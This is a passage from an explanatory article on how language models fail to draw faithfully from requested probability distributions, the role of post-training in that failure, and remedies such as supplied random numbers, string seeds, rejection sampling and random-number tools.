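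Too much switching between outcomes makes streaks too rare, which matters in any simulation where the harm comes from a streak, such as several bad harvests in a row. Twenty fair flips contain a run of at least five identical results about 46% of the time. If each flip has a 70% chance of differing from the one before, which is roughly how these models behaved, the figure drops to about 9%, even though the number of heads could still be right on average.

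To measure predictability, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each flip from the seven before it. For a fair coin, the average squared error is 0.25, because the best prediction is always one half. For sequences made up by people, it is slightly above 0.24, so they are only a little easier to predict. Most of the language models had lower errors than people, so their flips were more predictable. But Llama 3.1 reached 0.248, up from 0.149 for Llama 3, and at high temperatures GPT-3.5 was about as hard to predict as people.

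Some details don't resemble human behaviour. About 87% of people's sequences begin with heads when the instructions mention heads first, and 67% when they mention tails first. Qwen 2.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 47% of its sequences beginning with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first and 91% when they mentioned tails first. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin would produce about 6% of the time. A researcher who uses models in place of people would therefore get some human biases at the wrong strength, along with other biases specific to one model.

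The cause of the switching is not settled. It appeared in eight different wordings of the task and was strongest when the task was to assign patients randomly to a treatment. Memorised coin flips don't seem to explain it, because a search of more than two million documents found fewer than 20 such sequences. But formatting has a large effect. When Llama 3 had to write its flips without spaces, its switching rate fell from 65% to 38%, well below the 50% expected of a fair coin. The eight wordings all asked for letters separated by spaces, so the tendency to alternate is less general than those results suggest.

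These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones still do this. Five of the six models in Foster's experiment alternated even more, although that experiment differed in using a separate request for each choice.

### Samples that fit better than chance allows

One study seems to contradict all this. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) describe sample generation as a surprising strength of large models. They found that, on average, samples from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini were closer to the target distribution than those from Python's random number generator.

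The way the researchers asked for the samples explains this. In the smallest version of the task, the prompt listed 12 possible outcomes and how often each had occurred in 60 observations. The model had to write 84 random samples in one response. They calculated the total variation distance between these samples and the listed frequencies, and averaged it over 100 prompts. They did the same for 84 samples from Python.

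A model can do very well on this measure without drawing anything at random. It can multiply each listed count by 84/60, round the result and write each outcome that many times. An outcome that occurred ten times in the observations would appear exactly 14 times. For one of the distributions in the study, this gives a distance of about 0.014. Faithful random draws would give about 0.14, because the counts vary by chance.

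Results closer to the target than a random sampler's are therefore a warning sign. A single set of faithful draws can land unusually close by luck, but if the average distance from the target over 100 sets is well below what chance produces, something other than chance is keeping the counts near the target.

The researchers' own checks also found that the samples were not independent. They calculated a statistic that is near 2 when neighbouring samples are unrelated and near 0 when each sample resembles the one before. All six models failed, scoring between 0.002 and 0.64. Similar outcomes were clumped together, whereas the coin-flip sequences switched too often. One small model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, wrote in its reasoning that it would repeat each outcome according to its count and then shuffle the list. It then added that, "since I can't perform the shuffling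 here", it would present the counts instead.

When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini for one sample per prompt, it strongly favoured the frequent outcomes, as models did in the other single-draw studies, so the results are compatible. The models in this study were good at dividing 84 places among 12 outcomes in the right proportions, which helps to build a representative list but doesn't simulate chance. All of them did poorly when they first had to work out the proportions, for example by considering only the observations in which one variable had a certain value.

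### Flips supplied by someone else

In the experiments described so far, the models saw their own draws. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) instead gave models flips from a biased coin and measured the probability the models assigned to heads on the next flip. They read this probability directly from open-weight models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the study tests the models' predictions rather than sequences they generate.

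Without example flips, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on the base models, which kept the probability of heads at roughly 60 to 80% whatever bias the prompt gave. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%. Example flips worked better than stating the bias, and three were enough to bring the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 did not remove the error completely.

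The researchers compared this shift with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief from evidence. For a coin, the starting belief can be expressed as imaginary flips, with a heads and b tails. After n real flips with k heads, the estimated chance of heads is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Suppose a model starts with a belief worth seven heads and three tails, or 70% heads. If it then sees 20 heads in 100 flips, its estimate falls to 27/110, or about 25%, which is still above the observed 20% but much closer to it than to the starting 70%.

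The models' predictions broadly followed this rule, except that they gave recent flips more weight. To measure this, the researchers switched the coin's chance of heads from 75% to 25% after 50 of 100 flips and fitted a discount factor, the share of its weight that each old flip keeps when a new one arrives. The factor was 0.88 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so its estimate rested on the equivalent of about eight flips, and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version, or about two flips. Discounting makes sense if the coin may have changed, but otherwise it prevents a model that relies on two flips from settling on a stable estimate, however many flips the prompt contains.

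Learning a coin's bias from examples is also a different task from drawing with known odds. A model that is learning the bias should raise the probability of heads after a run of heads, because the run is evidence about the coin, whereas a model trying to make its totals match the odds lowers it. When the request states the odds, the probability should stay the same, because past results don't affect the next one. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found departures in both directions from the 50% that is correct for a fair coin. After four heads in a row, GPT-4 gave another head a probability of 0.1%, while Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 gave it 74%.

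## Why models can describe a distribution but not draw from it

A model that always answers A when asked to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30% may still be able to state those probabilities. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) gives an early example from matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. At the game's only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, both choose at random with even odds. A model stated this equilibrium correctly but couldn't play it, even when the prompt told it to.

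### Ten versions of one request

Jang and colleagues measured this gap by testing ten versions of a request on GPT-4o. The five targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, the numbers 1 to 5 with equal odds, and two uneven distributions over five options. Eight versions asked for one outcome per call, with 200 calls per target. The other two asked for the whole distribution, either as a list of 20 example outcomes or as probabilities from which ordinary software drew 200 outcomes.

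The eight versions that asked for one draw had mean total variation distances of 0.43 to 0.52. Both descriptions had a mean of 0.03, about what chance alone would produce with 200 faithful draws.

Most of the eight versions were attempts to correct the plain request, which scored 0.52. They told the model how often it had given each answer, named the bias, supplied 20 shuffled examples, or set out steps to think through. Naming the bias reduced the distance on the 70/30 choice from 0.30 to 0.125 but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 on a distribution with two peaks, so the average didn't improve. Another version told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching option. The model did the lookup correctly, but its numbers weren't random. For the 70/30 choice, they all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, below the 0.70 cutoff, so the answer was always A.

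Describing these targets is easy, because the request states the probabilities and the model only has to repeat them or turn "uniform" into five shares of 20%. Matching pennies is better evidence that a model knows the distribution, since it had to supply the odds itself. Jang and colleagues' test on opinion surveys, in which the models' descriptions came closer to real answers than the answers of simulated respondents did, is also better evidence.

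The lists of 20 also count as descriptions rather than draws. GPT-4o wrote almost the same sequence each time, alternating heads and tails for the coin and grouping equal values for one of the uneven targets. On the four targets the researchers tried with shorter lists, the distance was 0.05 or less with ten entries and between 0.30 and 0.60 with one.

Jang and colleagues repeated the plain request and the list request on five other model families. The table gives the mean distance over the five targets.

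| Model | One outcome per call | Lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful draws | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | below 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0 |

The gap between describing a distribution and drawing from it appears in every model family, though its size varies. GPT-5.4 spread its answers most widely. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it gave its most common answer, 73, in 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. Random draws would normally deviate from the target distribution, so the distances of zero are further evidence that the models construct their lists.

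A model that always returns its likeliest response can describe a distribution perfectly, because a description has one correct answer. To draw from the distribution, the model has to spread its probability over several acceptable answers in the right proportions. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about creative requests. The likeliest response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, but the likeliest response to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is itself a distribution. The paper reports that when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for US states with probabilities, its average answer was close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Direct requests for one state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. But a simulation may need a different distribution from the one in the text.

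### The temperature calculation

A model gives odds of 70 to 30 only when the temperature equals the gap between the two options' scores divided by about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 for GPT-4o on the 70/30 choice, so the temperature would have to be 17.4. At a temperature of 1, the model would produce the lower-scoring option, B, about once in 2.5 million calls. At 2, the highest setting the interface allowed, it would produce B about once in 1,600.

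Each target would also need its own temperature. For a 50/30/20 choice, the scores of the top two options differed by only 3.75, so a temperature of 7.3 would give the correct odds of 1.67 to 1, while 17.4 would give 1.24 to 1. For a five-option choice with top target probabilities of 40% and 30%, the gap exceeded 16, so the temperature would have to be above 55. No finite temperature can produce an even split from unequal scores.

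Telling GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time made its bias toward A worse. Without that instruction, the log-probability gap between A and B was 6.5, already enough for it to answer A in all 200 calls. With the instruction, the gap widened to 14.75, whereas choosing A 70% of the time requires a gap of 0.85.

### Base models and post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Jang and colleagues tested whether later training causes the collapse by comparing three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on the same five targets. The mean distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral v0.3 and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

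The base models weren't reliable samplers either. All three had distances of 0.30 or more from both uneven five-option targets. Tuning also didn't make every result worse. The tuned Llama's distance from the 70/30 target was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

OLMo-2's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. The mean distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. It then rose to 0.411 after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

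Additional training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model trained further on trillions of tokens, mostly code, without instruction tuning. Its distance was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

One weakness of these comparisons is that the base models received three worked examples in the prompt, while the tuned models received a plain chat request. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by using the same prompt throughout. They subtracted a base model's weights (its learned parameters) from those of its tuned version, then added different multiples of the result to the base model's weights.

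| Share of the tuning update added | OLMo-2, base to supervised | Qwen2.5, base to instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

Only the weights differed within each of these two pairs, so the tuning itself worsened the sampling. The tuned Qwen2.5 scored 0.540 with its usual chat prompt and 0.459 without it, so the prompt format probably accounts for part of the original gap.

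It remains unclear which aspect of the training is responsible. Each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before, so the figures show at which stages the distance grew but not what any stage would do alone. The experiment with weights doesn't separate the effect of the training examples from that of the training method. No comparable test exists for the largest commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

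Gu, De and colleagues found a similar difference in token probabilities, which avoid the noise of counting answers. They asked for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal odds, switched reasoning off, and read each digit's probability as the first output token. The base versions of Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B gave every digit between about 5% and 14%, and their total variation distances from uniform were roughly 0.12 and 0.11. After post-training, a single digit had 66% of the probability in Qwen3-8B and 69% in OLMo3-7B, and the distances were 0.77 and 0.65. The researchers conclude only that post-training may greatly amplify the problem.

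West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with four post-trained versions of each. They collected 1,500 integers from 0 to 10 from each model, one per request. By a chi-square measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as those of their base models. The base models already gave 7 most often, but only by a modest margin, whereas Meta's own instruction-tuned version gave it most of the time. At both sizes, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was the closest to uniform of the four post-trained versions.

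When West and Potts asked for ten integers at once, the base models' lists most often contained three repeated values, as random lists do. The post-trained models' lists most often contained none, which should happen in about one in 650 random lists. Post-training therefore also seems to strengthen the tendency to balance a list, at least in Llama 3.1.

### Rewards for single answers

One explanation is that post-training usually scores responses one at a time. Suppose a grader draws A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and rewards the model if its answer matches. A model that always answers A is rewarded 70% of the time, while one that samples from the same 70/30 distribution is rewarded only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The reward therefore favours collapse onto the more likely answer. Jang and colleagues suspect that single-answer rewards have this effect in practice, but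 they didn't test it.

The argument is weaker if every acceptable answer earns the same reward. If heads and tails both earn 1, the expected reward is 1 however the model divides probability between them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that putting all the probability on one correct response is optimal if the objective contains only this reward. The same proof shows that any other distribution over correct responses is also optimal.

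Training can still favour one correct answer over another, even when both earn a reward of 1. In a standard gradient step, an answer's score changes in proportion to p(R − J), where p is its probability, R its reward and J the model's current average reward. As long as some responses are still wrong, J is below 1, and the score of a common correct answer rises more than that of a rare one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards one outcome to the expected-reward objective itself.

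Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which opposes this pressure. The objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward.

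Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original proportions. If the starting model outputs heads 60% of the time and heads and tails receive the same reward, the trained model should still output heads 60% of the time. But a small difference in reward can change the proportions greatly. With β at 0.1, an extra reward of 0.5 for heads multiplies its odds by e^5, or about 148, raising its share from 60% to 99.6%.

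Real training may not reach this ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied very simple models in which each token depends only on the one before, with a reward for valid outputs and none for invalid ones. With a weak penalty, 99.6% of the outputs became valid, but they had almost no variety. Their average distance from the paper's target distribution was 0.70, although a model of the same kind could have reached 0.36. The result held for all eight starting models. Language models are far more flexible, so they may not behave the same way.

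Rewards for correct answers can't explain the whole collapse. OLMo-2's distance rose by 0.206 in total, but only 0.031 of that came in the stage that used such rewards. Mistral's tuned model also got worse, though its developers describe its tuning as supervised, without reinforcement learning from human ratings.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's answers either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. The example answers in the training data may therefore matter more than the method.

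### Raters' preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues propose that the collapse comes partly from the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer familiar and predictable material. If raters favour typical text even when it is no better, a model trained on their ratings will learn to produce it.

To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to rate a response as more helpful than its pair if a base model assigned it a higher probability. The estimated strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another.

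Zhang and colleagues then model the reward as true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of the response's probability under the base model. If several answers are equally useful, the solution from the previous section makes each answer's new probability proportional to its base probability raised to the power γ, where

γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the base model's existing preferences. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7, and a 60/40 preference for heads would become 94/6. Lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.15 would have the same effect. These figures only illustrate the formula, since β varies between training runs and the researchers estimated α from probabilities per token rather than for whole responses.

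This account could explain both collapse and the model's own preferences. When a prompt gives A a probability of 70%, a base model is likely to put somewhat more probability on A, and sharpening then makes the model answer A almost every time. Swapping the odds would change the answer to B. When the odds are even, sharpening would instead exaggerate a mild preference for 7 or heads.

But sharpening alone can't change which answer is most likely. In Gu, De and colleagues' data, the OLMo3 base model gave 4 a slightly higher probability than 3, at 13.6% against 13.2%. In the post-trained model, the probability of 3 was 69% and that of 4 was 4%. Unless the prompt format changed the ranking, something besides sharpening must have contributed.

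Zhang and colleagues' measurements of poems suggest that training without ratings also reduces variety. They scored how much poems by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. More than two-thirds of the fall came before the model had learned from any preference comparisons. Preference training then nearly halved the remaining score, which fits their account.

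### Differences between tuned models

Instruction-tuned models differ in how strongly they concentrate their probabilities. Gu, Pang and colleagues sorted eight of them into two types, based on the token probabilities in the models' long lists. Deterministic models (D-models) put nearly all the probability on one token at every step, while exploratory models (E-models) have token probabilities closer to the requested ones. Llama 3.1, Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were D-models, while Mistral-Small, Gemma-2 and GPT-4o were E-models.

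The D-models and E-models diverged late in the computation. In most of the open-weight models, the options had similar probabilities in the early layers, then one option's probability rose sharply near the output. That probability stayed near 100% in the D-models, while the E-models' probabilities moved back towards the target. Raising the temperature also flattened the E-models' probabilities more than the D-models'. The E-models still put more probability on the top option than requested.

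The researchers tested whether D-models get their totals right by raising the probability of whichever value has appeared too rarely so far. They rejected this idea because the correlation between a value's shortfall and the next change in its probability was below 0.1. They suggested that the models instead follow a plan for the whole list, but did not test this. Their regression could also miss compensation that happens in sudden jumps rather than in proportion to the shortfall.

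GPT-4o's classification as an E-model depends heavily on the task. It spread its probability over several numbers in these lists, but nearly always gave the same answer when Jang and colleagues asked for a single draw. A model with moderate token probabilities in a list may therefore not draw faithfully when asked for one outcome.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, saw a similar dependence on the task. They told models how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked for a prediction for 100 flips. They then simulated ten new flips, using the predicted share as the probability of heads, and repeated the process. If a model simply scales up each result, for example from 7 in 10 to 70 in 100, the process eventually gets stuck at all heads or all tails, and the starting count determines the odds of each. If the model's estimates vary like random draws from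 a fixed belief, the starting count stops mattering.

GPT-4o-mini followed the deterministic pattern even at a temperature of 1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B did not. When the task was to predict a man's lifespan from his current age, the answers of all six models stopped depending on their starting point. Both tasks elicited estimates rather than random draws, but the results show that the same model can be nearly deterministic on one question and variable on another.

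### Whether training hides an ability to randomise

Perhaps models that know the right odds could also draw from them, but something later in the computation interferes. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports interference of this kind in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters nevertheless cooperated in every round when they had to answer directly. Llama-3-8B almost always defected.

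The researchers converted the activity after each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers into probabilities of cooperating and defecting. Defection was more likely through roughly the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% near the end, before the last layer lowered it to 39%. In Llama-3-70B, a similar late rise ended at 82%. The researchers could move the smaller model's probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to about 93% by fixing the strength of one internal signal at a single layer.

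The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" triggered the late rise. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square", the rise disappeared, and the larger models stopped cooperating in every round. They also claim that the size of the last-layer correction matches how the models play when they reason step by step. Their own results contradict this, because Llama-3-70B had a small correction but defected in almost every round when it reasoned this way.

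Post-training doesn't seem to have created this override. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the probability of cooperating reached about 99% and the last layer didn't reduce it. Instruction tuning weakened the effect, the opposite of what the sampling experiments found. The paper suggests, only as an interpretation, that the model absorbed a cooperative tendency from human text.

The override also suppresses defection, a fixed choice that requires no randomness. In matching pennies, the same internal signal did not reliably control the model's moves, and the larger models played the two moves about equally often mostly by alternating. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 12 games whose only equilibrium requires random play, using the neutral labels that don't trigger the override. None of the four models came near the equilibrium in any game.

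## Ways to supply the missing randomness

Most current models can state the requested odds and do the arithmetic that turns a random number into an outcome, so the obvious remedy is to give them the random number. It can come from the user's software, from a tool, or from the many small random choices that the sampling software makes while the model writes. Developers can also train a model to bring its own probabilities closer to the requested ones.

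### Converting a supplied number

The simplest remedy is to have ordinary software draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and add it to the prompt, so the model only has to convert it into a choice. For equally likely options, the model multiplies u by the number of options, drops the fraction and counts that far into the list, starting from zero. With the seven colours from the earlier example (red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black), 0.639 × 7 is 4.473. Dropping the fraction gives 4, which selects the fifth colour, purple. If the probabilities are unequal, each option gets an interval as long as its probability. Gu, De and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to choose left, right, up or down with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The supplied number, 0.337, fell in the interval for "right", which runs from 0.2 to 0.6, so the model answered "right".

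A draw from a bell curve takes more work. The inverse-distribution method takes a number u between 0 and 1 and returns the value that has a share u of the distribution below it. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.02501 and asked for a draw from a bell curve with a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1. The model started from the fact that 2.5% of a standard bell curve lies below −1.96. It then divided the difference between 0.02501 and 0.025 by the height of the curve at that point and added the result to −1.96, which gave −1.9598. Adding the mean gave −24.9598, which is correct to four decimals.

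One number can be used to make two random choices. Gemini 3 Pro had to draw from a mixture of two bell curves, weighted 40% and 60%. The supplied number was 0.639, which is above 0.4, so the model picked the second curve. It then rescaled the interval from 0.4 to 1 to run from 0 to 1, which turned 0.639 into 0.399, and used that number to draw a value from the curve.

How well this works depends on the model's size. Gu, De and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as a pass. The models with at least 4 billion parameters passed on the digits 0 to 9, but passing on the bell curve took at least 8 billion. The four models that passed on digits all had a p-value of 0.23, as expected if they converted the same supplied numbers without mistakes.

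The random number has to come from outside the model, because the numbers GPT-4o made up in Jang and colleagues' test weren't random. Each draw also needs a fresh number, so 10,000 runs of the manager's ten-task project would need 100,000 of them. Software that can draw those numbers can also compare them with 0.30 without the model. Having the model convert the number makes more sense when the draw is one step in a task that needs language, such as choosing which of several customers complains next and then writing the complaint.

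### Running a generator by hand

Because a pseudo-random number generator is deterministic, a model could in principle work through one on paper. Gu, De and colleagues put the code for a simple generator and a seed in the prompt and gave the models no tools. Each step computes

new state = (1103515245 × old state + 12345) mod 2^31,

where "mod 2^31" means the remainder after division by 2,147,483,648. The last digit of the state is the random digit. If the seed is 1, the sum is 1103515245 + 12345 = 1103527590. This is already smaller than 2^31, so it becomes the new state, and the digit is 0.

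Qwen3-1.7B gave the correct digit 21% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Larger models did much better, at 93% for Qwen3-4B, 98% for Qwen3-8B and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were similar when the models had to compute a number between 0 and 1 and any answer within 0.01 counted as correct.

The method fails at the second step. With a small seed, the first multiplication is manageable, but the state it produces usually has nine or ten digits. Starting from seed 1, the next step multiplies 1103515245 by 1103527590, which gives a 19-digit product. The code for bell curves always needs two steps because it combines two uniform numbers. No model that Gu, De and colleagues tested passed the bell curve test this way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than 5% of the values right.

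In a printed example, Gemini 2.5 Pro computed the first state correctly, but its next product was off by about 0.01%. Even this small error ruined the result, because the generator keeps only the remainder, which depends on every digit of the product. The model got 0.408 for its second uniform number instead of 0.600.

Even with perfect arithmetic, the quality of the random numbers depends on the seeds. The researchers gave each call a different seed, such as the call number plus a constant. With this generator, raising the seed by 1 adds 1,103,515,245 to the state and, if the result is too large, subtracts 2,147,483,648. The last digit therefore always moves up by 5 or 7, starting again from 0 after 9. Seeds 1000, 1001 and 1002, for example, give the digits 1, 8 and 3. Each digit can be followed by only two others, although the overall frequencies are very even. The p-values for Qwen3-8B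 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 1.00, a closer fit than random draws would normally produce.

Random seeds would solve this problem, but models can't supply them. When the researchers asked the models to make up a seed first, the models chose certain seeds too often, and the results were biased again. A user who has a source of random seeds could skip the generator and give the model random numbers to convert.

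### Building a random number from a string

A model with no outside source of randomness still has the random draws that the sampling software makes to choose each token. These draws make little difference to a direct answer, because nearly all the probability is on one option. But if the model first writes a string of arbitrary characters, the software makes many draws in which the probability is spread more evenly. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) turns this into a prompting method. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and then manipulate it, in a way the model chooses, to sample from the target distribution.

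One common method is to add up the string's character codes and take a remainder. Suppose the string is "Kq7" (real ones should be longer). The standard codes of its characters are 75, 113 and 55, which add up to 243. To choose among the seven colours, the model divides by 7 and gets a remainder of 5, which means the sixth colour, pink. For a 70/30 choice between A and B, it can divide by 100 instead. The remainder is 43, which is below 70, so the answer is A.

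When the odds were unequal, DeepSeek-R1, the model in Misaki and Akiba's analysis, often used a rolling hash instead. A rolling hash multiplies each character's code by a different power of a fixed number and adds the results, so the order of the characters matters. "Kq7" and "7qK" have the same plain sum but usually different hashes.

The researchers tested five models in ten rounds of 100 calls for each target. They measured error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another distance between distributions that is 0 for a perfect match. The table multiplies it by 1,000. The coin had a 30% chance of heads, and the nine-option target gave one option a 36% chance and the others 8% each.

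| Model | Coin, direct | Coin, with string | Nine options, direct | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 3.5 | 297 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 117 | 9.6 | 290 | 34 |
| o4-mini-high | 86 | 13 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2.5 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 1.5 | 138 | 18 |
| Python's generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 14 | 14 |

GPT-4o's direct score of 117 is exactly what a model would get by always answering "tails". With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that write the longest reasoning, came close to matching Python's random number generator. The other three improved greatly, but their errors on the nine options were still larger than chance explains, though this was least clear for o4-mini-high.

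Misaki and Akiba also compared the method with other prompts on DeepSeek-R1, using up to 64 options. The best alternative was to send 50 paraphrases of the request with the options in random order. This worked well when the odds were even but much less well when they weren't. That fits the two failures described earlier, since shuffling averages out a preference for certain positions but can't stop the model from choosing the likelier option too often. Supplying a random string from outside also helped, though at uneven odds the model did better with strings it had written itself. The researchers suggest that the model writes strings that are easier for it to process.

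The theoretical argument explains why a biased string can be good enough. Suppose the model chooses among M options by adding character codes and taking the remainder, where M is a prime number. Suppose also that the characters are independent, and that the remainder of each character alone has a total variation distance of d from uniform. After n characters, the distance of the final choice from uniform is at most

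(√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d)^n.

With seven colours and a d of 0.3, the limit on the bias is about 0.10 after five characters and 0.007 after ten. Adding characters reduces the bias quickly if d is below 0.5, but the formula gives no guarantee if d is larger.

Each character in a model's string depends on the ones before it. A second theorem allows for this, but it assumes that every character in the alphabet has some minimum probability at every position, and that the hash function is chosen at random from a suitable family. A model that almost never repeats a character could violate the first assumption. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorems are.

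The method often fails on models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, which may not do the arithmetic correctly. Larger models can fail by taking shortcuts. In one case, QwQ-32B used only the first character of its string, so its preference for certain first characters biased its answers. The method also needs a temperature above zero, because at zero the same prompt would produce the same string, and therefore the same outcome, in every new conversation.

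### Accepting or rejecting proposed outcomes

Rejection sampling is a statistical technique for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. *Flipping Against All Odds* adapts it to language models. A program flips a fair coin to propose an outcome. The prompt describes the target distribution, the fair coin and the proposed outcome, and the model decides whether to accept that outcome. If the model rejects it, the program flips again.

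The model should accept an outcome x with probability

A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x)),

where P(x) is its target probability and Q(x) is its probability under the proposal. The constant M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x) over the outcomes, which keeps A(x) from exceeding 1. For a task with a 30% chance of being late, P/Q is 0.6 for "late" and 1.4 for "on time", so M is 1.4. The model should accept every "on time" and 43% of the "late" proposals. Out of 100 proposals, it would then keep about 50 that are on time and 21 that are late, and 21 out of 71 is 30%.

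The researchers tested every probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 100 outcomes each, and added up the 101 total variation distances. A model that always returned the more likely option would score 25, and one that sampled faithfully would score about 3. Averaged over four wordings, Llama 3.1 70B scored 19.8 when it answered directly and 6.1 with rejection sampling. Rejection sampling also helped GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 72B, and in most cases it cut the score by more than half.

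The program's coin now supplies much of the randomness, so the method can help even though accepting 43% of proposals is itself a random choice with stated odds, the task at which models fail. A model that has collapsed completely would accept a proposal whenever the acceptance probability is above one half. If the target is 40%, it accepts every proposal and ends up at 50%, an error of 10 points instead of 40. If the target is 30%, it rejects every "late" and does no better than it would without the coin. Over all 101 probabilities, this model would score about 14 instead of 25.

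To separate the effect of the coin from the effect of the prompt, the researchers fixed the proposed outcome at 1 and used the model's decision to accept or reject as the draw. Llama scored 11.9, so the wording alone accounted for part of the improvement. The reason is unclear. In its reasoning, the model usually computed P/Q without dividing by M. When the researchers told it to include M, it computed the right probability, but its score rose to 18.4, almost as bad as answering directly. In the full method, the same instruction raised the score only from 6.1 to 7.4.

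The paper also derives how much error can remain. Suppose the model always accepts when it should, and otherwise its acceptance rate is off by at most c. With a fair coin as the proposal and a target probability p below one half, the total variation distance is at most

(1 − p)c / (1 − (1 − p)c).

If a model that answers directly is also off by c, rejection sampling is guaranteed to do better only when c is less than p/(1 − p). This limit is about 0.43 for a target of 30%, but only about 0.01 for a target of 1%. The guarantee therefore requires the most accuracy for rare events, which are often the reason for running a simulation. The comparison also assumes that a model is equally inaccurate in both tasks, which may not be true.

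The method is a roundabout remedy in practice, because the program that flips the fair coin could draw the outcome with the right odds without the model. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a modest amount of outside randomness can correct much of a model's bias.

### Calling a random number tool

Many models can now call tools, so the user doesn't have to put a random number in every prompt. Foster repeated the two-letter experiment with an added paragraph in which he told the models they could use a tool that returns a new random number from 0 up to 1. They could draw up to four numbers per decision and choose whether and how to use them. The table shows the average gap between stated and observed probabilities, in percentage points, with reasoning on. The last column shows the gap that exact draws would show by chance, which is larger for the commercial models because Foster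 collected fewer of their answers.

| Model | Without tool | With tool | Exact draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

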